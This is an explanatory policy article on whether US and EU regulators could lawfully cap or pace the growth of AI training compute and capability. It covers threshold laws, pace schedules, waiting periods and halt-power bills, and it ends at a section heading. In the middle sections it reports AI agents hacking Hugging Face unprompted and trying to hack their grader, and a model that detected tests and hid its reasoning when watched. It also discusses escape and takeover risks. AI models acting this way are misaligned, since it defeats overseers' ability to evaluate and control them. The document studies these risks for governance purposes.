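# Binding limits on the growth of AI compute and capability: whether regulators could lawfully impose and enforce them

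## What a binding growth limit is, and what the law requires today

A binding growth limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal rule that forbids developers to increase the computing power used for their models, or the models' capabilities, beyond a fixed level or faster than a fixed rate. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has such a rule. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed several versions because they worry that the most capable models could help people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, or could escape their developers' control. The US state laws that address these dangers require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but do not limit how large a model they can train.

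### Compute, training and capability

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, distinguishes two meanings of "compute". The word can refer to hardware, meaning chips and the machines around them, or to the amount of calculation a task takes. That amount is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The article compares it to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works, would then be the car's speed. Frontier AI laws use the total number of FLOP rather than FLOP per second.

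A training run produces a model. Chips process a huge body of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Developers then refine the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for good answers to adjust the weights further. Answering a user's request takes little compute, but a popular model handles so many requests that together they can use more compute than training did.

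The figure 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 million billion billion operations, recurs in American law. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and a hundred thousand such chips running continuously would take about twelve days. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to research that the article cites. That is 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, a year.

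Capability means what a model can do, such as passing a professional exam or solving a mathematics problem. It generally increases with training compute. The error in a model's predictions falls smoothly as compute, data and model size rise together, a pattern known as scaling laws. Practical skills improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and then arithmetic appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring.

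Better algorithms also raise capability without extra compute. The same article cites estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held, a company limited to 10²⁷ FLOP for three years could then train a model as capable as one that would have required 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. Capability can therefore keep growing under a compute limit, so a legislature has to decide which of the two it wants to limit.

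### Four instruments

Legislatures can tie legal consequences to AI development in several ways, and public debate often runs them together.

A threshold is a level above which duties begin. For example, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP might have to file a safety report, but could then continue.

A level cap is a level that nobody may pass, for example a ban on any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP.

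A pace limit restricts how fast AI compute or capability may grow. Under a limit of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP could use up to about 3.2 × 10²⁷ next year and 10²⁸ the year after. At the historical rate, it would have reached 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁸ by that second year, so this limit slows the developer without stopping it. A compulsory wait between successive models is also a pace limit.

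A halt power lets an authority stop the training, release or use of a particular model after finding it dangerous. For example, if a regulator learns that a released model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, it could order the company to withdraw the model.

Only the level cap and the pace limit are growth limits. Both bind every developer in advance, without a finding that any given model is dangerous, and much of the legal difficulty comes from that. To use a halt power, by contrast, a regulator needs evidence about a particular case.

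The popular term "kill switch" adds to the confusion. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York indicated in September 2026 that the state was considering kill switches that could isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Whether that would amount to a halt power depends on who may use the switch, because requiring a developer to build one does not give the state authority to order its use.

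### The laws in force are thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have enacted closely related frontier AI laws. The duties in New York's law and most of those in Illinois's start in January 2027.

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Operations used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes count towards the total. Anyone who has begun to train such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

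The statute places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

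New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the State Senate, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same compute and revenue triggers. They differ from California's law mostly in deadlines, registration and audits.

| Law | Duties begin | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
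| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, registration every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Same as California | As in New York, but with yearly registration and a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities"; no revenue test | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |

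In all three states an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

The European trigger is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Passing it puts a general-purpose model in the Act's top tier, but the European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. The count of three is almost certainly too low, since it depends on outsiders' estimates and includes no model from Anthropic, which is among the companies that must register in New York according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE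 Act*.

None of these laws limits growth. A company that trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP next year would owe California the same kinds of documents as one that had barely passed 10²⁶. Nor do the newer state laws contain a shutdown provision. California's earlier bill SB 1047 had one, and CSIS calls it among the most controversial parts of the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. (The European Commission does have enforcement powers over individual models.)

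A few provisions resemble a ceiling but do not limit a model's size or capability. New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact people, and neither statute lists a model's size or capability as a ground for rejecting it. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's framework and reporting rules, and has no authority over how powerful the model may be. California adopted standards and a registry for AI auditors in September 2026, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported, but SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an auditor.

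The duty to follow one's own framework constrains developers more, and it is the closest these statutes come to a ceiling. If a company writes that it will stop training once a model reaches some dangerous capability, all three states require it to do so for as long as that commitment stands. But the company can remove the commitment by rewriting its framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

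Federal law requires even less. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ figure as a threshold for reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked it after taking office. Congress has considered many AI bills but has passed no frontier AI statute.

### How a regulator gets its power

An American regulator has only the powers that Congress or a state legislature gives it by statute. This enabling statute creates the regulator or adds to its tasks, and sets what it may do, to whom and for what purpose. Within those limits, a regulator mainly acts by making rules or issuing orders. Rules bind everyone in a category from then on, and the regulator usually publishes a draft and takes comments before making them. Orders decide single cases, such as by granting a permit, imposing a penalty or banning a product. A company that objects can go to court, where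 judges will ask whether the statute authorized the action, whether the regulator followed the required procedure, whether its reasons fit the evidence, and whether the constitution allows the result.

The RAISE Act illustrates how a statute limits what its regulator can do. The legislature wrote the 10²⁶ and $500 million figures into the statute. It put an office within the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of administering the law, and authorized that office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article", including extra reporting or publication requirements. The office may penalize a company that fails to register, but only after notice and a hearing. For a missing safety framework or an unreported incident, the state attorney general has to bring a civil action. If the office now adopted a rule against training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a court would very probably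 strike it down, because the rule would implement nothing in the act, whose declared aim is more transparency.

Legislatures delegate decisions like these to agencies because statutes are slow to change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that agencies can draw on specialists and can update a rule far more easily than Congress can amend a law. But opponents can challenge a regulation on grounds that they could not use against a statute. The choice between statute and regulation matters a great deal for a growth limit, because a yearly rate or a capability level might need revision every few months.

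Past and present schemes differ widely on who may change the compute threshold. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the compute figures from 2027, but a separate minimum of $100 million in training costs would have stayed in the statute. Executive Order 14110 left the whole "set of technical conditions" to the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold as technology changes.

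A mandate is narrow when the statute confines the regulator to a defined task and leaves it little choice about goals. SB 1047's agency would have had a narrow mandate on that point, because it could have changed only certain numbers in the definition. The Commerce Department's mandate was broader. A regulator with a narrow mandate can still be powerful. A body whose only job was to set the maximum size of a training run each year would have enormous power over one of the largest industries in the country.

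In the United States, when Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. In 2024, federal judges stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as they had done for forty years under the *Chevron* doctrine. An agency that claimed the power to cap AI training under a vague phrase in an old law would therefore have to persuade a court that the phrase grants that power.

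The type of body matters too. An agency belongs to the executive branch or, as an independent commission, stands somewhat apart from it. It writes rules, investigates, and often decides cases. A tribunal decides applications or disputes under a particular statute, usually with specialist members, and does not usually write general regulations. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges in the Library of Congress, is a partial exception because it hears evidence from the parties and then sets royalty rates that bind whole industries. A court belongs to the judiciary and hears disputes under the law generally. It can enforce a limit against a developer or annul one that goes beyond what the statute allows, but an American court would not normally choose the FLOP figure itself.

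### The questions in dispute

Supporters and opponents of a ceiling disagree about whether any existing statute would support one and, if not, whether Congress could let a small agency, a tribunal or an industry body set the number. They disagree about whether a limit would violate developers' rights to speech and property, and whether a single state could impose one on companies that sell across the country. They also disagree about practical matters, including what quantity the law should use to express the limit, whether inspectors could detect a breach, and how much developers would lose, both from the rule itself and to foreign rivals. The more basic dispute is whether a limit is needed. Some people think the speed of growth is itself dangerous because safety work cannot keep up with it. Others think only particular models are dangerous, and that a power to stop those models is enough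 or even goes too far.

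## The case for a ceiling: rate limits, waiting periods and permits

Supporters of a ceiling usually argue that making powerful models safe takes time, and that competing companies will not take that time unless a law restrains them all. They disagree about what the law should require. Some want a yearly limit on training compute, some want a compulsory wait before a new model helps to build the next, and others want a permanent ban on machines that outperform people.

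### Why time, and why a law

Calls for a pause go back to at least 2023, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks they made little sense then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how training goes wrong. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, provided developers spend it on alignment, the work of getting models to do what people intend.

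Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, that summer without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims and more skill could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident did happen, but the forecast is one executive's and he gives no calculation to support it.

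OpenAI's Astra model gives the claim about time some firmer support. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe. OpenAI, which had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, released Astra anyway.

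Rodriguez uses the same case to explain why voluntary restraint does not last. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Every company might prefer a slower race and still have reason not to slow down first. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

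A law changes each company's incentives because it also binds its rivals. Competitors could instead agree among themselves to hold back their products, but they would risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Many of the industry's employees accept this argument. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual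 actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The letter is weaker evidence for a ceiling than its signatures might suggest. It concerns tools that would let governments slow AI development later and endorses no limit, so a signatory could consistently oppose every design below. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 and find three claims implicit in the text: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and an option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. They think these claims are uncertain enough that the government should, for now, stick to preparations it would not regret if the risks proved overblown.

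### A schedule for compute

The earliest of these designs is the easiest to write down. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOM a year from 2020 until 2050. The largest training run that the schedule permits is

C(t) = C₀ × 10^(0.2t)

where t is the number of years since the start of 2022 and C₀ is 10²⁴ FLOP, Nardo's approximate figure for the large training runs of that time. Each year multiplies the limit by 10^0.2, which is about 1.58, so the limit grows by 58% a year. It doubles when 10^(0.2t) equals 2. That gives t = log₁₀(2) ÷ 0.2 = 0.301 ÷ 0.2, or about 1.5 years, which is 18 months.

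When Nardo wrote, training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, it would grow 100,000-fold in ten years. The schedule would spread the same increase over 25 years.

The original schedule's limit for 2026 is 10^24.8, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's extra duties begin. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which Nardo estimates used 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have been legal until March 2029. CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026, so the largest models are at least 16 times over that year's limit, and the schedule does not reach 10²⁶ until 2032. If a legislature enacted the schedule unchanged now, frontier developers could not train another model as large as those they already have for at least about six years.

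The law could instead restart the schedule from the present. Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP and the law took that as C₀ at the start of 2027. Developers could then train with up to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ in 2029, and nobody would have to shrink their training runs. But if the limit starts from wherever the industry stands on the day of the agreement, anyone who wants a looser limit gains by dragging out the talks. Nardo chose a fixed date in the past to prevent this. A tenfold difference in C₀ is equivalent to five years of permitted growth.

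Nardo also saw that raw FLOP would be an incomplete measure, and suggested an "effective training footprint" instead, which includes the compute that went into any earlier model the developer builds on. If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the footprint of a model that uses it rises by the same factor. This rule would be severe if it applied to every improvement. At the rate in the previous section, better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. The footprint of the same raw FLOP would then rise 2.5-fold a year while the limit rose 1.58-fold, so the raw FLOP that a developer could lawfully use would fall by about 37% each year.

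The choice of 0.2 has a weaker basis than the formula's precision suggests. Nardo modelled the proposal on the 2°C target in climate policy, a single number that people with different motives could support, and so deliberately gave it no single official justification or legal mechanism. Nardo does mention that 0.2 OOM a year was the growth rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and that an economy needs perhaps 5 to 10 years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. Neither point connects 0.2, as opposed to 0.1 or 0.4, with a level of danger. A campaign can manage without that connection, but an agency that adopted the figure as a rule would have to give a court reasons that fit the evidence.

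Regulators also can't adjust a fixed schedule in response to news. Another proposal would set two adjustable compute thresholds. Above the lower one, inspectors would monitor the training run, test the model for dangerous capabilities during training, and have the power to pause the run if they found any. The developer could appeal for permission to continue. Runs above the upper threshold would be illegal by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly each day on a published timetable, which would avoid the burst of growth that might follow the end of an outright pause. If a discovery let developers get more out of the same compute, an international board of independent experts could vote at short notice to lower the thresholds. A run above the upper threshold could go ahead if a supermajority of the board found its safety case convincing and the representatives of all participating governments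 agreed.

This version uses judgement instead of a formula to deal with Nardo's algorithm problem. It also lets a board of experts make a planned training run illegal almost overnight, and a developer that had already bought the chips would be quick to question the board's legal authority to do so.

Draft treaties take the same approach further, because a country that limits itself has to worry about the others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement, including 2025 drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre. Some set a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible and require control of all hardware capable of exceeding it. Four, including these two drafts, would require an authority's approval before training begins. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes furthest in several respects.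 It would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. It is also one of two proposals that would cap chip production, which restricts growth a step earlier than a limit on training does.

An international cap can in principle last much longer than a national one. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, since China would need roughly that long to catch up if American companies stopped. An agreement that included China might gain years or even decades. The group still suggests starting in the United States, partly because negotiations take time and partly because Chinese companies, which learn from American models, would have less to copy.

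### A wait between generations

The waiting period restricts what a developer may do with a finished model but does not limit the size of the training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed it as one of five principles for federal legislation. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The developer could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

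The purpose of the wait is to slow a feedback loop in which a stronger model speeds up research, the research produces a still stronger model, and people understand less of the work each time. Companies have used AI for years to filter data or make chips run more efficiently, and Amodei has no objection to that. The wait is meant to delay the move from such help to what the essay calls "full" recursive self-improvement, where models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

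Suppose, for illustration, that capability on some scale doubles with each generation of models and that a generation takes four months. Capability then doubles three times a year, which is eightfold growth. If the waiting period delays every generation by its full length, growth falls as follows.

| Wait | Length of a generation | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 14 days | About 4.5 months | About 6.5-fold |
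| 60 days | 6 months | 4-fold |
| 90 days | 7 months | About 3.3-fold |

The real delay would be shorter, because people would continue to work during the wait and could use older models. If research went at half speed, a 60-day wait would delay it by only 30 days, a generation would take five months, and capability would still grow 5.3-fold a year. Half speed is probably too pessimistic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models to be improving not quite twice as fast with AI help as without it. A developer under the rule would lose only the newest assistant and could still use the previous one.

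Forecasts from a more detailed model support the same conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait beginning in January 2027 would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about 2 months, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The estimate is also generous to the proposal because it applies the wait to every small improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

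Anthropic has promised to try a much shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer close to worthless. He calculated that if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, even assuming no progress during the waits. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, several times the delay Lifland's model predicts.

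Häggström also complains that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. The company's chief executive publicly recommends at least 60 days for everybody but has committed the company to 14. Its reluctance to act alone illustrates why supporters want a law.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but acknowledges that the estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company has more advances to use when training begins. A law that only postponed training runs might therefore achieve very little.

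The waiting period has advantages as a regulation. It applies to everybody, and compliance depends on a date that a company can record. The burden also varies with the danger. If AI contributes little to research, a company loses little by keeping its newest model out of that work, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will have much effect have less reason to object. The AI Futures Project adds that the public would tend to see new models before the laboratories used them for research. Others want a stronger limit. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

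Amodei combines the waiting period with controls that depend on how dangerous a model is. Under his proposal, the government could halt the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would also set capability levels that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security. This is a conditional cap on capability, but the essay doesn't specify the levels. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he prefers capability levels to caps on compute.

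It is not yet clear how hard Anthropic will push for any of these measures. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill the company had supported so far, an industry draft from October, contained none of them.

### Shares of compute, older models and a risk budget

The AI Futures Project published a longer list of four options in August 2026, a week after the employees' letter. A government could adopt them roughly in order as it became better at supervising companies, though it should choose only one of the middle two.

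The first measure is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies keep to themselves. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute on inference (running existing models to answer requests) for outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still prepare data in advance and make existing models cheaper to run.

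The second option loosens this by setting minimum shares. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because safety research is hard to distinguish from other research, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that passed off ordinary research as safety research would then fund all of the work and give its competitors the benefit. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, in case companies misused all of it, and raise it once publication seemed to prevent misuse. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let them use the customers' 70% to produce training data.

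Fixed shares slow a company down without limiting its growth. Under a 5% share, a developer with a million AI chips may use 50,000 of them to improve its models. If it buys another three million, it may use 200,000. The group therefore wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and tighten the shares if models improve too quickly. The shares then become a way to enforce a pace limit, and somebody has to decide what pace is acceptable.

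The third option would let developers use a model in AI research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. That is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's waiting period. In the example above, nine months of full delay would lengthen each generation to 13 months and reduce growth to about 1.9-fold a year. The group also sees a safety benefit in keeping the newest models out of AI research, because a model that secretly worked against its developer would have less chance to shape its successor.

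The last option limits risk instead of compute or capability. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's activities in the coming period lead to an irreversible catastrophe. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. The company could choose how to stay below the limit, perhaps by using a safer but less efficient type of model or by withdrawing one that behaved badly.

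The 1% monthly limit comes from illustrative guesses. The AI Futures Project supposes that three frontier companies would need 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. It puts the risk of an AI takeover on that path at 75%, and thinks regulation might reduce it to 40% without losing the lead over China. If each company runs a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, which is close to 40%. But the scheme is meant to slow the transition, and if it took 30 months, the monthly limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

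These numbers are startlingly high for a legal standard. US aviation rules, as the paper points out, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A legislature would have to write into law, or let an agency write, that a company may impose a one-in-a-hundred monthly risk of human extinction or permanent subjection. The paper defends the figure as what one country could achieve alone, but it is hard to imagine a member of Congress voting for it in those words.

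In August the group thought the risk limit would be the best regime if done well, because it would slow companies most when slowing mattered most. A rule based on a constant share of compute provides much of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak and less useful for safety research. But the risk limit depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule about shares of compute applies to all companies alike.

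By December, doubts about case-by-case approval had prevailed, at least for the near term. According to Common Dreams, two of the group's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so such approval might do little more than give companies a stamp of approval. Lifland now recommends limiting the compute that companies devote to AI research, and pausing that research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. If Westover and Sheffield are right about the science, their argument also counts against Amodei's capability levels, because an agency would have to judge whether safety had improved enough to allow a model.

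The authors think the federal government could impose pacing with almost no preparation, though they accept that some of their proposals may need an act of Congress. They are not lawyers arguing from a statute, so their claim that little preparation is needed is best read as one about practicality.

### A power to order limits

The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but it does not set a rate. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, released it as a discussion draft in the week of December 4, 2026. Like two other bills before Congress, it would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among the two most comprehensive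 so far. The other bills would regulate particular models but not the growth of capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

This is the most direct proposal for limiting growth by regulation, and the most ordinary in form, since Congress often tells an agency to control a danger and lets it set the numbers. The regulator could start with a 60-day waiting period, for example, and lengthen it without a new vote in Congress if models were still improving too fast. But Congress would not have decided how much growth is too much, and opponents would certainly ask a court whether Congress had given the agency enough guidance.

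Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If capabilities doubled every four months, as in the invented example, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a regulator needs some months to hire staff and learn how to measure what it regulates. But Congress could cover the gap without waiting for the regulator to exist by putting a transitional rule in the statute itself, such as a fixed waiting period that applies from the first day.

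### A ban with permits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar consider these measures too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Common Dreams quoted Sanders comparing the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff, who has to "hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the accelerator.

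Pace limits delay the date on which developers reach a given capability but don't settle whether they should reach it at all. Even Nardo's strict schedule would permit a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2047. A delay can satisfy someone who expects safety research to succeed in the time gained. Sanders and Casar assume that some systems would be too powerful for anyone to control, so delaying those systems would not be enough. They propose a level cap that does not expire, with a pause while the government decides what to allow beneath it.

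The bill's cap rests on a definition of superintelligence rather than a numerical threshold. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of the bill that defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The summary also includes systems capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. This second part describes what the sponsors fear, but a developer could hardly test for it before training. The first part is easier to test and much broader. Models already match or exceed people at many mental tasks, so the law's scope depends heavily on whether it means some tasks, most of them or all.

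Below the cap, the bill would require developers to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would license laboratories and authorize advanced AI development, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Only the department's secretary could set and update the criteria for "advanced AI", using an adaptable, rolling threshold. The most serious violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten years.

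The rolling threshold could allow much of the adjustment that Nardo's schedule leaves to a formula. If a new algorithm let a company reach last year's frontier with a tenth of the compute, the secretary could lower the threshold to match. But a threshold in this bill determines who needs a permit, and the penalties for not having one include prison. Lowering it would therefore widen the reach of a criminal law, and a laboratory might need a permit for work that had not required one a few months earlier.

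## The case against a ceiling: emergency stops only, or no binding limits

Many people who want a federal AI law would let the government stop a particular model once there is evidence that it is dangerous, but would otherwise leave developers free to build larger ones. President Trump and several of his officials oppose giving the government even that power and prefer voluntary commitments.

### Stopping one model at a time

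Supporters of relying on halt powers argue that a model's training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would block a harmless model that needed twice as much compute and permit a dangerous one that needed half. It would also restrict a careful developer because of what another developer's model might do. A halt order must be based on facts about a particular model, so the company can dispute those facts, or fix the problem and continue.

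The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must reach the scale that California's SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk, and it must come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

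Suppose an outside evaluator concludes on March 1 that a model could break out of its developer's computers and attack a power grid. The evaluator has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who issues a provisional order on March 5 after only a preliminary determination. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If the Secretary does nothing more, the order lapses on April 19, 45 days after it reached the company. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

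No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or up to $900 million over a 90-day order, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

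An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not get around it by copying that model's abilities into a successor. This is the closest the bill comes to restricting growth. Each order must identify a developer and its models and describe how the danger arises, so the Secretary could not use the power to cap training across the industry.

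Supporters of a ceiling can fairly reply that a halt power is only as useful as the evidence about each model, and the inconclusive tests of OpenAI's Astra show how poor that evidence can be. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a Secretary would struggle to apply it to a model that is harmless in itself but might help to build a successor that nobody can control. A waiting period does not require a finding that catastrophe is imminent.

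Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the December version, unlike the original, does not override stronger state laws. It still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but Trahan says the two are still talking.

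Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company may not release an advanced model until it has approval, whereas under FRONTIER it may release a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger. Inconclusive test results, like those for Astra, therefore favour release under FRONTIER but can favour delay under MONITOR. But MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, so it would not by itself prevent a company from training a much larger model.

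### Anthropic's AEGIS Act

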